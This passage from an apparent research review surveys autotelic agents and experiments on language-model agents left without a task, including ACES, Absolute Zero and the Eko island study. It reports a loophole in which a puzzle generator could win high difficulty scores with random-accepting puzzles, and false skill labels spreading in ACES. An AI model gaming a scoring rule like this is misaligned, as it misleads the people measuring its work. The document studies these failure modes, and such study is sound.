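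An agent with expert help learned faster than MAGELLAN. Gaven and colleagues had sorted its goals by type and put all the impossible ones in one group, which it could easily learn to avoid. MAGELLAN's random picks kept landing on impossible goals, which made up most of the list. MAGELLAN caught up in one test, where the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones while the agent was still learning to grow carnivores.

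The language model in these experiments had only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against applying the results to real-world settings. The agent was autotelic only in the weakest sense, since the researchers wrote the list of goals and the simulation determined whether the agent had succeeded.

### Getting beyond past experience

An agent can select only goals it can represent, and many agents build their goal space from what they have already encountered. An agent whose goals are images, for example, may train a network on pictures from its camera and use it to generate new pictures as goals. Colas and colleagues point out that these goals stay within the range of the agent's past experience. Suppose the arm has pushed the block to positions 2, 5 and 6. It may generate position 4 as a goal, even though the block has never stopped there, but it won't generate position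 14. It can start aiming for positions that far away only if it accidentally pushes the block to 14.

Language can help agents invent goals because words can be combined to describe things nobody has seen. IMAGINE, a system from 2020, learned in a simulated playroom where a partner program described in sentences what the agent had just done. From these descriptions, the agent learned to test whether a sentence was true of a situation. It could then invent goals by recombining parts of sentences it knew. After hearing "grasp red cat" and "grow blue plant", for instance, it could set itself the goal of growing a red cat. Colas and colleagues report that inventing goals this way improved the agent's exploration and its ability to generalise.

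IMAGINE invented goals by combining words supplied by its partner. It judged its own success with a test learned from the partner's descriptions. That test was least reliable for the most original goals, because the partner had never described anything like them.

People also pick up many of their goals from others as they learn language. A child who wants to build a snowman has probably seen one, or at least heard of one. In *Language and Culture Internalization for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022), Colas, Karch and colleagues proposed that artificial agents should learn in a similarly social world. They built on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children turn their conversations with others into tools for their own thinking. For example, a girl whose father talks her through a jigsaw puzzle may later talk herself through one.

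An agent that absorbed a culture in this way could adopt goals it would never have found by exploring, along with standards of success, such as what makes a good snowman. Much of the novelty would then come from people, although the agent could still combine what it had learned in its own ways. The 2022 article suggests that language models could stand in for a culture, since they learn from so much of what people have written.

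### Tasks and puzzles from language models

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) used language models to invent tasks for a simulated robot. A model receives a selection of earlier tasks, including some that the robot failed to learn, and proposes a new one. A model then writes a program that defines the task's surroundings, a reward and a separate test of success. For the task "run forward", the reward might depend on the robot's speed at each moment, while the test only checks whether the robot has gone far enough. If the robot cannot learn a task, the model can revise it. Failures also influence later proposals. For example, after the robot failed to get through an obstacle course, the next proposal was a course with fewer obstacles.

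In the longest run, the system went through 200 proposals. It started from three tasks without moving objects and later proposed tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. Faldor and colleagues did not train a robot in this run but assumed that one could solve every task, so the result shows only how varied the proposals were. They trained robots in five shorter runs. In the one they describe in detail, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six.

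In OMNI-EPIC, language models supply the new tasks and the tests of whether the robot has completed them. The tests were not very reliable. When Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to make the same judgment, their answers agreed with the tests 72.7% of the time. Some of the robot's apparent successes may therefore be tasks that most people would say it had failed.

Programming allows a firmer test, because a computer can check an answer by running it. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) presents ACES, a system that invents programming puzzles in Python. Each goal is a combination of skills from a list of 20, such as recursion and geometry, which gives about 21,700 possible goals. ACES picks a combination at random, shows a language model three puzzles that need similar skills, and prompts it to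 write harder ones that need exactly this combination. A second model then tries to solve each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards a puzzle if every attempt fails, and otherwise scores it higher the less often the model succeeds.

The resulting puzzles were hard. The best of the 11 language models that Pourcel and colleagues tested solved 47.3% of them at the first attempt. The puzzles' variety was harder to confirm, because Python can check an answer but not which skills a puzzle requires. ACES leaves that to a language model. In early trials, the generating model wrote simple puzzles but listed rare skills in their descriptions, and the labelling model accepted the lists. ACES then favoured these puzzles as examples for new ones, so the false descriptions spread. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this happened when ACES started with only three puzzles, and most of the skill combinations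 soon appeared to be covered. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model describe each finished puzzle without seeing which skills ACES had asked for.

The difficulty score also has a loophole. A puzzle could accept answers at random, one time in 50, regardless of what the answer is. It would have about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, so ACES would probably keep it and give it close to the highest possible score. Pourcel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not see it happen.

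### Learning from problems of one's own

ACES collects puzzles but does not train a model on them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds this step, so that a language model both sets the problems and learns from trying to solve them. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The same model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

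The model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Its reward for proposing a problem depends on p, its average success rate at that problem:

reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

This favours the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderately difficult ones. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves four times in eight earns 0.5.

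The abstract also says that the model proposes tasks to maximise its own learning progress, but the formula uses only the current success rate. On its own, the formula would reward the coin-flip goal as much as the improving one. Zhao and colleagues deal with chance separately, by running each program twice and accepting it only if the outputs match. This filter is coarse because two tosses of a fair coin match half the time.

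Training started from an existing language model and one example program, which returned its input. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three sets of coding problems. Its average on six sets of maths problems rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on problems about programs. Overall, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had collected. Larger models improved more overall, by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

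The "zero" in the title means that the model was given no practice problems from outside. The original model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and the researchers chose the three kinds of problem and the rule for rewarding proposals. Within those limits, the model came up with the new problems and Python checked the answers.

Later research suggests that this outside judge is important. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) examines R-Zero, a similar system without one, which estimates a problem's difficulty from how much the solver's answers agree. The proposed problems stopped becoming more varied early in training, at about the point where earlier work had found that the solver stopped improving. The lack of a judge is a bigger problem for tasks such as writing a poem, which may have no correct answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under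 Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that in such fields a model may alternate between proposing trivial tasks and impossible ones, because it has no success rate to guide it.

A reliable judge does not guarantee new ideas, however. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which problems have new wording but need the same reasoning. A system that compares each problem only with others in the same batch can also fail to notice when the model returns to problems from earlier rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study in which models that trained on their own problems got worse unless the system both controlled what entered the training data and tied the rewards to something real.

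Even without such a collapse, models may run out of things to teach themselves. *Tool-R0* (2026) finds that this kind of training often levels off near the limits of the model's knowledge, and suggests bringing in a stronger model as a teacher. Another remedy is to base the questions on passages from a collection of documents, as in SPICE, a system mentioned in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026). The model still writes the questions, but some of the novelty again comes from people.

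### Goals that look pointless

Children readily invent goals that nobody has suggested to them. Many of these goals have no obvious use, and children may even make them harder on purpose, like those who added steps to a fetching task when they did it playfully. When a child adds her own rule, she makes the task new and also decides whether she has followed the rule.

*In Praise of Folly* (2024), by the cognitive scientists Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz, argues that people often pursue goals that serve no practical purpose and promise little information. The three researchers think such goals are valuable because they give people something to reason about. A child who wants to cross the living room without touching the floor has to work out how far she can jump and whether a cushion will slide. She might never have asked these questions otherwise, and the answers remain useful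 after the game. Other people can use her ideas without sharing her goal.

In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while searching for the philosopher's stone, which was impossible to find. By the standard of learning progress, he should have spent his time on something else, because the stone was like the impossible goal in the table. Artificial agents can also benefit from pursuing impossible goals, as one of the kitchen agents did with the help of relabelling.

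This does not show that pointless goals are usually worth pursuing. Brand is famous because he found something, and plenty of other alchemists did not. It is also hard to show that a game teaches a child nothing. Following a pattern on the floor may be good practice for balance, so an agent that chose goals using a sufficiently detailed measure of learning progress might have chosen it too. Chu and colleagues have a stronger case when the benefit comes from an idea that nobody could have predicted, because no record of past progress would point towards it.

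### Can a formula capture what is interesting?

An agent can also make steady progress at something that is not worth learning. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that keeps arranging silverware in slightly different ways. It can learn each arrangement, and it will never run out of new ones. They doubt that any simple formula can exclude such cases, and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, may produce endless trivial variations. They suggest instead asking a language model which tasks are interesting, because it has learned what people find interesting or boring from a great deal of writing.

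One experiment compared three ways of choosing tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It included 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, 90 "boring" tasks that differed from these only in number, such as collecting five pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agents always failed. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. An agent that picked tasks at random learned 4, and one guided by learning progress learned 55. A third agent, also guided by learning progress, used a language model to identify boring tasks, almost never practised them, and learned 82. On the 15 interesting tasks alone, the three agents learned 3, 9 and 14.

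Zhang and colleagues had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and they gave the language model examples of how to choose. So the experiment partly shows that the model could reproduce their judgement. But that judgement was useful, since the agent learned more tasks in total, even counting the boring ones. Presumably an agent that becomes good at collecting wood can usually also do boring variants of the task, such as collecting five pieces.

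Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) defend the search for a formula in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. Their proposal starts from compression, which means describing the same data more briefly. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 bits to store its observations, then discovers a rule that takes 100 bits to state and leaves 600 bits of detail unexplained. The full description now takes 700 bits, so the agent has made 300 bits of compression progress. It could make no such progress on pure noise or on something it already understands completely.

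However, an agent can measure this progress only after it has done the work, and it has to choose what to study beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as the compression progress that an agent can expect from further effort. They ask whether the agent can predict this from its progress so far. Imagine a learner that tries increasingly complex explanations of its data. Let m be the complexity, in bits, of the explanation that brought the last improvement, and t the complexity that the learner has now reached. Under two standard assumptions about what data the world is likely to contain, the probability of any further improvement is roughly

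2^−(t − m)

if we ignore smaller terms. Each further bit without an improvement halves the probability. A gap of 3 bits gives about 1 in 8, and a gap of 10 bits about 1 in 1,000. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran more than 2 billion short programs in three very simple computing systems and found a similar pattern.

On this account, how recently an agent made progress matters much more than how large the progress was. Suppose its success rate at one goal rose from 0.30 to 0.50 some time ago and has not moved since, while its rate at another has just risen from 0.30 to 0.32. Methods like MAGELLAN rank goals by the size of the change, so they would rank the first goal higher if they compared success rates over a long enough period. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's result implies that the agent should choose the second. They expect their findings about compression to apply to other kinds of learning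 progress, but have not proved it.

They accept that asking a language model works in practice, but object that the model predicts what a person would want to learn next, whereas a machine that knows different things and learns differently may benefit from something else. A language model also has no special ability to predict what it will itself soon be able to learn. Human ideas of what is interesting may be a poor guide to subjects that nobody has explored.

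Compression seems to handle the silverware better than success rates do. An agent that treats every arrangement as a separate goal can make progress at each of them. But once it understands how to arrange silverware in general, another arrangement hardly helps it describe its experience more briefly. The idea is difficult to apply because no program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, and the proofs involve computations far too long for any physical computer. The prediction also depends on what we assume about the world. Under a third assumption, which gives less weight to data that take a long time to compute, the theory predicts almost no further progress, however recent the last improvement was.

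Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that an experienced agent could learn different assumptions for different subjects, and so expect more from a mathematical proof than from a noisy recording. This makes their view closer to that of Zhang and colleagues than it first appears. Such assumptions could come from a model trained on human writing. An agent could start with the model's estimates and correct them as it learns where it is actually making progress.

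Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to definitions based on novelty and learnability, citing Sigaud and colleagues among others, because an agent could keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They instead ask how much information about its environment an agent needs to earn a given average reward. An agent choosing among eight slot machines never needs more than 3 bits, which is enough to specify one machine. Under their definition, learning is open-ended only if the information needed can keep growing in proportion to time. In their example of an environment where it can, the agent chooses from an endless list of features, about one in six of which is worth having.

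This definition assumes the reward is already specified, which suits an agent trying to get as much reward as possible from a fixed source. An autotelic agent's reward depends on which goal it has picked, so it would have to choose its goals before it could work out which information was useful.

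## What language-model agents do when given no task

Most of the agents described so far choose goals using a component that engineers built for this, such as a sampler or a rule for scoring proposals. An ordinary language-model agent has no such component. It consists of a language model and a program that gives the model some text, carries out whatever action the model writes, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Developers train these models largely to do what users ask, so it is not obvious what an agent would do without a task.

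A language model produces output only in response to text, so an experimenter who wants to see what an agent does without a task still has to write it a prompt. The wording of that prompt can affect what the agent does.

### Projects, self-experiments and philosophy

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six of the strongest models of mid-2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in cycles and ended each cycle by writing a note to itself. The program then restarted it with the note and its earlier messages. The agent could store and search memories and write to a human operator, who answered but did not usually start a conversation. It could not run code. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

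The agent received the same prompt at the start of every cycle, which included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose for itself what to explore.

The agents stayed active in all 18 runs, and Szeider sorted their behavior into three patterns. In seven runs the agent carried out projects. One agent, running on o3, decided to study ant colonies and devised an algorithm in which simulated ants mark bad routes with a repellent scent. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. Since it could not run the program, it went through the code step by step and found four bugs.

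In four runs the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to write to the operator. When the cycle began, it read its notes about itself instead. It recorded the prediction as false and designed a new test in which it would predict only the type of action.

In the other seven runs, the agent reflected on its own nature. An Opus agent began with the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. It applied the puzzle to its own identity and later turned to theories of consciousness.

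The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Opus produced reflections. Only Grok produced all three patterns. But three runs per model is a small sample, and Szeider kept the models' temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, at 0.2 or below. A low temperature alone would make runs of the same model more alike, although Grok's runs differed even at a temperature of 0.

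The operator also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked what its purpose was, the operator said it was to observe "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them". The agent then chose emergence as its first topic, possibly taking the idea from the reply. Sonnet agents averaged about eight messages to the operator per run, while o3 agents averaged less than one.

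Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training text and the way companies trained them, not to self-awareness. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session, but ten cycles may be too few to show how such agents change over time.

### Stock exercises and idle runs

Smaller models have been less inventive. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters. Their agent could run code, read and write files, and keep a long-term memory in one of those files. They instructed it to propose its own task whenever the user had not given it one, and reminded it just before that step, so it was still following instructions when it invented a task. They also told it to be curious, explore its files and write down its progress.

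Over a series of runs, the agent decided to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that check for square or perfect numbers. It solved its own tasks very well. But these are standard exercises for beginning programmers, and Nachkov and colleagues point out that they are common in training data.

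The agent also sometimes proposed the same task in the next run because it had not recorded finishing it, or had recorded the result without the task. Its tasks varied most when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. It looked at its files only when instructed to explore, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task but did not save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

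Nachkov and colleagues report these observations without counts. They suggest that the model had probably never been trained to propose tasks, and that such training could make it better at doing so.

Many agents do not even propose a task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or older, the files of an imaginary public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained unfinished work, including decisions nobody had made and gaps in the records. They came with one of three open-ended prompts: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" or "You have no assigned task".

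The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but wrote a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% they wrote no files and mostly looked through existing ones until they reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something.

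Both this study and Szeider's tested Claude Sonnet 4. It was active in all three of Szeider's runs but produced something in only 32.2% of Kozachek and Srivastava's, typically by reading each file once, writing one summary and stopping. The comparison is rough, because Szeider would count a run of pure reflection as activity, while Kozachek and Srivastava would probably count it as idleness. But Szeider's prompt asked for continuous exploration and the program kept restarting the agent, so whether the same model looks self-directed or idle may depend on the setup.

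### Choosing potions

These studies let agents do almost anything, which makes their choices hard to compare with a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the player chooses one of six potions and tries to brew it. Each potion requires two or four ingredients in the right order, and some potions are made from others. The player learns only whether the recipe worked.

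The game starts with 12 practice rounds in which the experimenters assign the potions, followed by 144 rounds in which the player chooses freely. It ends with a surprise test in which the player has to make each of the six potions four times, as well as two new ones whose recipes the player could infer. The researchers had data from 175 people, who got no extra reward for learning the recipes, and ran each of five models 50 times. The models played in text, and the prompt before each free round included the question "Which potion would you like to create?"

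To measure how varied the choices were, Molinaro and colleagues used entropy,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆)

where p₁ to p₆ are the proportions of free rounds spent on each potion. H is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often.

| Player | Goal entropy | Repeats the previous goal | Success in free rounds | Success on the six potions in the test |
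|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and then kept brewing it. This explains why it did so well in the free rounds and so badly in the test, where getting only one of six recipes right gives a score of about 17%. Qwen3 behaved similarly. An agent that chose goals by learning progress would have moved on to other potions.

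Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing the same potion, but it usually didn't find the recipe. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, varied its goals but learned little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception: it chose easy potions and repeated its goals about as often as people did, and it learned nearly every recipe. Its choices were still less varied than people's on average, and its runs resembled one another more than people's did. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its entropy to 1.70 and its test score to 100%. The same prompt made GPT-5 more repetitive, with an entropy of 0.04.

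People also searched in a more orderly way than the models. Many tried recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, such as the first and second, then the first and third. They did this about 13 times on average, compared with fewer than four for any model. A person who searches in order has to remember only the last attempt. But when the researchers limited how much of the game the models could see, the models did not start searching this way.

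An earlier analysis of the human players may explain why people keep working at a potion they cannot yet make. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) argue that people also respond to progress that has not yet changed their performance. For example, four ingredients can be added in 24 orders. A player who has ruled out 20 of them has never succeeded, so her measured learning progress is zero, but the chance that her next attempt will work has risen from 1 in 24 to 1 in 4. She can notice this because she knows which orders she has tried.

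Differences in instructions may partly explain why the models repeated themselves, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models' prompt introduced the game as one "where you create potions by combining ingredients", so a model could have taken its task to be filling the flask as often as possible. Brewing the same potion 144 times would then have been sensible. The people played apprentices, a role that suggests learning. But when the researchers had GPT-5.4 play on a website with the full human instructions, it still repeated its previous goal 84% of the time, had an entropy of 0.30 and scored 18% in the test.

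The repetition seen with potions also appeared in a fishing game, where players filled a net with one kind of sea animal and lost the contents if they switched to another. People tend to stick with their first choice for too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even more persistent, switching in only 10 of 40 runs and only once in each. GPT-5 was also more persistent than people, while Gemini and Qwen3 were about as persistent as people and Centaur switched too readily.

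The potion game tests only the weakest sense of "autotelic", because the players choose their goals from a list. GPT-5 played at its lowest reasoning setting, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier. Molinaro and colleagues accept that newer models might behave differently.

### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer experiment with a more recent model. The researchers connected Claude Code, a programming assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island has hills, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, which the researchers named Eko, perceives all this as text. It can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. The instructions do not mention that a hard enough impact from the rock creates extra cubes.

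Thirteen separate agents each spent 30 hours on the island. Every hour, the program cleared the model's working context and reset the island. Only the agent's files survived, including a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. The opening message was just "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

The agents built towers, laid out mandalas and letters, and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Eight recorded reaching the top of the Spire. One agent spent most of an hour spelling its name with 31 cubes. It also threw the ring into the sea, then arranged stones into a heart as a memorial. Another never climbed any of the raised platforms and spent most of its time making pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

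Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with four features that historians, philosophers and biologists have used to identify play.

| Feature | Where it comes from | Example on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and challenges that the player invents | The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles | An agent tried to hop around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground |
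| Repetition with variation | The biologist Gordon Burghardt required play to recur without being rigidly the same | An agent drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions |
| Make-believe | Roger Caillois described players who act "as if" while knowing that they are pretending | An agent laid out a clock face and, at four o'clock, went to stand as its hour hand |
| Activity for its own sake, with goals held lightly | Burghardt wrote that play is its own gratification | An agent took a last walk among scattered blocks, knowing that the next reset would remove them |

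The child who crosses the living room without touching the floor also shows at least the first and third features. The fourth is what "autotelic" means when it describes an activity. None of the four requires the player to enjoy playing, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether Eko has any subjective experience.

They also had Claude Opus 5 rate the first ten hours of these runs alongside ten-hour runs with two smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. All three models showed the four features, but Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on each.

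### What the island agents learned

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. Thirteen new agents, identical except for their blank memory files, did the same tasks.

Experienced agents usually did better than new ones. When asked to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, they averaged 10.3, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. Another task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The twelve original cubes are enough for only two, so building more requires discovering how to make cubes with the rock. Of the experienced agents, 62% built more than two towers, compared with 15% of the new ones. More than half of the new agents failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground, compared with three of the experienced ones. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

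The underlying model was the same in both groups, so the difference had to come from the files. To confirm this, the researchers deleted every mention of one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' files and compared the edited and original versions over five attempts at each task. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Another lost its notes on jumping before throwing, and its time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the separate task, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

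Cloos and colleagues had not known that jumping before a throw would help. An AI model that wrote part of the simulator had made thrown objects inherit some of the thrower's speed, which nobody had asked for. Six of the 13 agents discovered this. One noticed that a block thrown during a jump went much higher than expected, and suspected that the block was inheriting the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown while the agent was falling would not go as high as one thrown from standing. The block reached a height of about 32 when the agent threw it on the way up, 20 from standing and 16 on the way down.

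The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this false belief significantly improved its score for the tallest tower. The agent that never climbed had recorded, as a verified fact, that jumping was useless for climbing, and had advised its future self not to waste time trying. It never tested the claim again, so it ruled out a whole class of goals by mistake.

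These tests show that the agents learned something useful without being assigned tasks. The tests do not show that agents learn better from play than from assigned practice, because the comparison agents had no experience of the island. They also do not show where the agents' goals came from, since notes on how to make cubes would be just as useful if a person had told the agent to investigate the rock.

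### Does acting without a task show a self-set goal?

An agent that does something organised without being given a task has not necessarily set its own goal. Organised behaviour may not require a goal, or the prompt may have contained one.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the first assumption. The researchers took situations from the middle of assigned tasks, kept the record of what the agent had done so far, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The model could either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol, the most capable of the five models tested, acted in 94.6% of its responses in a simulated shop, 81.3% in a simulated household and 36.7% in a set of science tasks.

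In the household, the agent acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf. When it had a real choice to make, it acted only 28.9% of the time. The situation can therefore trigger a sensible-looking action that serves no goal, much as the sight of a lever can make a rat press it out of habit.

This explanation works less well for the island. The agents did not start in the middle of anyone's task, and they often described an outcome before trying to bring it about. The agent that hopped between cubes tested a single hop, then wrote that it would try to go around all eight. That is good evidence of a represented goal. After the first hour, though, each agent had notes about its earlier projects, which it could use to decide what to do next.

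#### Goals hidden in the prompt

Some systems have many instructions even when they have no explicit task. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that starts working by itself when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It chooses its own tasks, but only from built-in routines for patrolling the system and improving itself, so its designers have already decided the purpose of the work.

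A prompt to "explore" is a milder case. It gives the agent a goal, because an agent can explore well or badly, and the agent may adopt narrower goals as means to it. Szeider's prompt included an instruction to explore, as did one of Kozachek and Srivastava's. Nachkov and colleagues went further and told their agent to propose tasks.

Cloos and colleagues stress that they did not tell Eko to generate tasks, create, experiment or play. But a file called SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. An agent that follows this description has a reason to keep trying new things, so the variety on the island might come from the file.

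To check, the researchers ran five more Opus agents without it and cut the rest of the added system prompt to the workspace's location, the fact that the workspace lasts between sessions, and how to connect to the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that the prompt did not supply the goals.

Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the full prompt, including the file, but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or working on their files. This comparison also suggests that the choice of model mattered more than the description of Eko's character.

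But five runs is not many, and the analysis only checked which activities from a fixed list appeared in each agent's notes. The researchers catalogued play episodes only for agents that had the file. So agents without it may, for example, have built and climbed as much as the others but engaged in less make-believe.

The smaller prompt was also not neutral, because the memory files kept their original instructions to label unproven ideas as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. Some of Eko's scientific habits may come from these instructions. Repeating the experiment with blank memory files would help test this.

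#### Who keeps the agent going

The automatic messages also stayed in place. They did not specify what the agent should do, and some agents replied to several in a row with just a full stop each time. The researchers report that the model often ended its turn as though it had finished. Even with the messages, agents became less active after a few hours and tended to fall into idle loops, so the program cleared their context every hour.

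Cloos and colleagues conclude that Eko did not simply wait. This is true of the whole system, which includes a program that kept prompting the model. The model came up with the particular goals, but it kept working in large part because of the prompting. The researchers expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at working for long periods.

Agents don't necessarily start projects just because they are kept running. In Kozachek and Srivastava's idle runs, agents had up to 50 turns and could stop at any time, but most continued to the limit without writing anything.

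The hourly reset may also have encouraged repetition with variation. The agent that drew 25 figures began each session with the same objects in the same places and a list of what it had already made, then picked a shape that was not on the list. A person in the same situation might well do the same. The agent still chose to draw a sailboat, but the regular pattern of new drawings came from the experiment's setup.

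#### Familiar ideas

These goals are rarely surprising. Prime checkers, the ship of Theseus, basketball and Christmas trees all appear often in human writing. An agent with no task might just be producing what usually comes next in a text about someone with free time.

Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the island was new to the model and what the agents learned there improved their later performance. This argument is convincing for the techniques, since an agent could not have learned how to climb this particular Spire from its training data. It is less convincing for the goals, because an agent could have taken the idea of bowling from its training and learned on the island only how to knock down the blocks.

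A familiar goal can still be one that the agent generated, since children also get most of their games from other people. An agent that decides to mount a ring on a hill and throw cubes through it has adapted a known game to objects that nobody designed for that game. Whether the goal is the agent's own in some deeper sense is a separate question.

Familiarity does affect how much we can infer from one impressive example. If a model has read thousands of stories about castaways, building a monument may be the easiest thing for it to write next. Goals that respond to something the agent has just discovered are more informative, such as wanting to know whether a block thrown while falling won't go as high.

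#### Grading by a language model

People could hardly read hundreds of hours of transcripts closely, so Cloos and colleagues used language models to analyse them. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the activities, so for the main runs it was classifying its own behaviour. A language model also compiled the catalogue, which lists 682 episodes of play in 23 runs. The average was about 38 per run for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5.

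The researchers had Claude Opus 5 compare the three Claude models without knowing which was which. Their instructions for the catalogue required evidence of physical action on the island, not just talk, and allowed the judge to report no play.

The definitions are a bigger problem. The catalogue counts changing or abandoning a self-set goal as a sign of play, because this suggests that the goal mattered less than the activity. One entry describes an agent that carried the ring up to decorate the Spire. The ring didn't fit there or on the next platform, so the agent left it on a third. But people also change their goals for practical reasons when they aren't playing, as furniture movers might when a sofa won't fit through a door.

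Language models can also disagree widely when they grade behaviour. Szeider had all six models rate how much experience each of the 18 agents had, on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings of the same history could range from 1 to 9, and the correlation between raters was 0.23. The ratings of play may be more reliable, because experience is harder to judge than whether an agent is following a rule. But the fivefold difference between Opus and Haiku still depends on how one judge applied one set of definitions.

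Some episodes do not depend on a judge. One of the island agents set itself the challenge of juggling two blocks, recorded ten successful rounds in a row, and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried for 50, and its program recorded 50 successes in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, because a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. After the first round, it had been catching the blocks almost as soon as it released them. It cancelled the record, concluded that most of the earlier ten rounds were probably false too, and tried again with a pause long enough for the blocks to fall. This time ten rounds took 30.7 seconds.

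Anyone can check those times. Nobody had asked the agent to juggle, and it would have had a perfect score if it had kept its first test. It switched to a stricter test because the first did not measure what the agent was trying to do. This is one of the clearest cases in these studies of an agent judging for itself whether it has reached its goal.

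## Artificial life and the claim that goals need something at stake

The island agent that noticed its juggling was impossibly fast was judging its own success, but it had nothing to lose by failing. A bacterium that never finds food will die. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a system can have goals of its own only if its existence depends on what it does.

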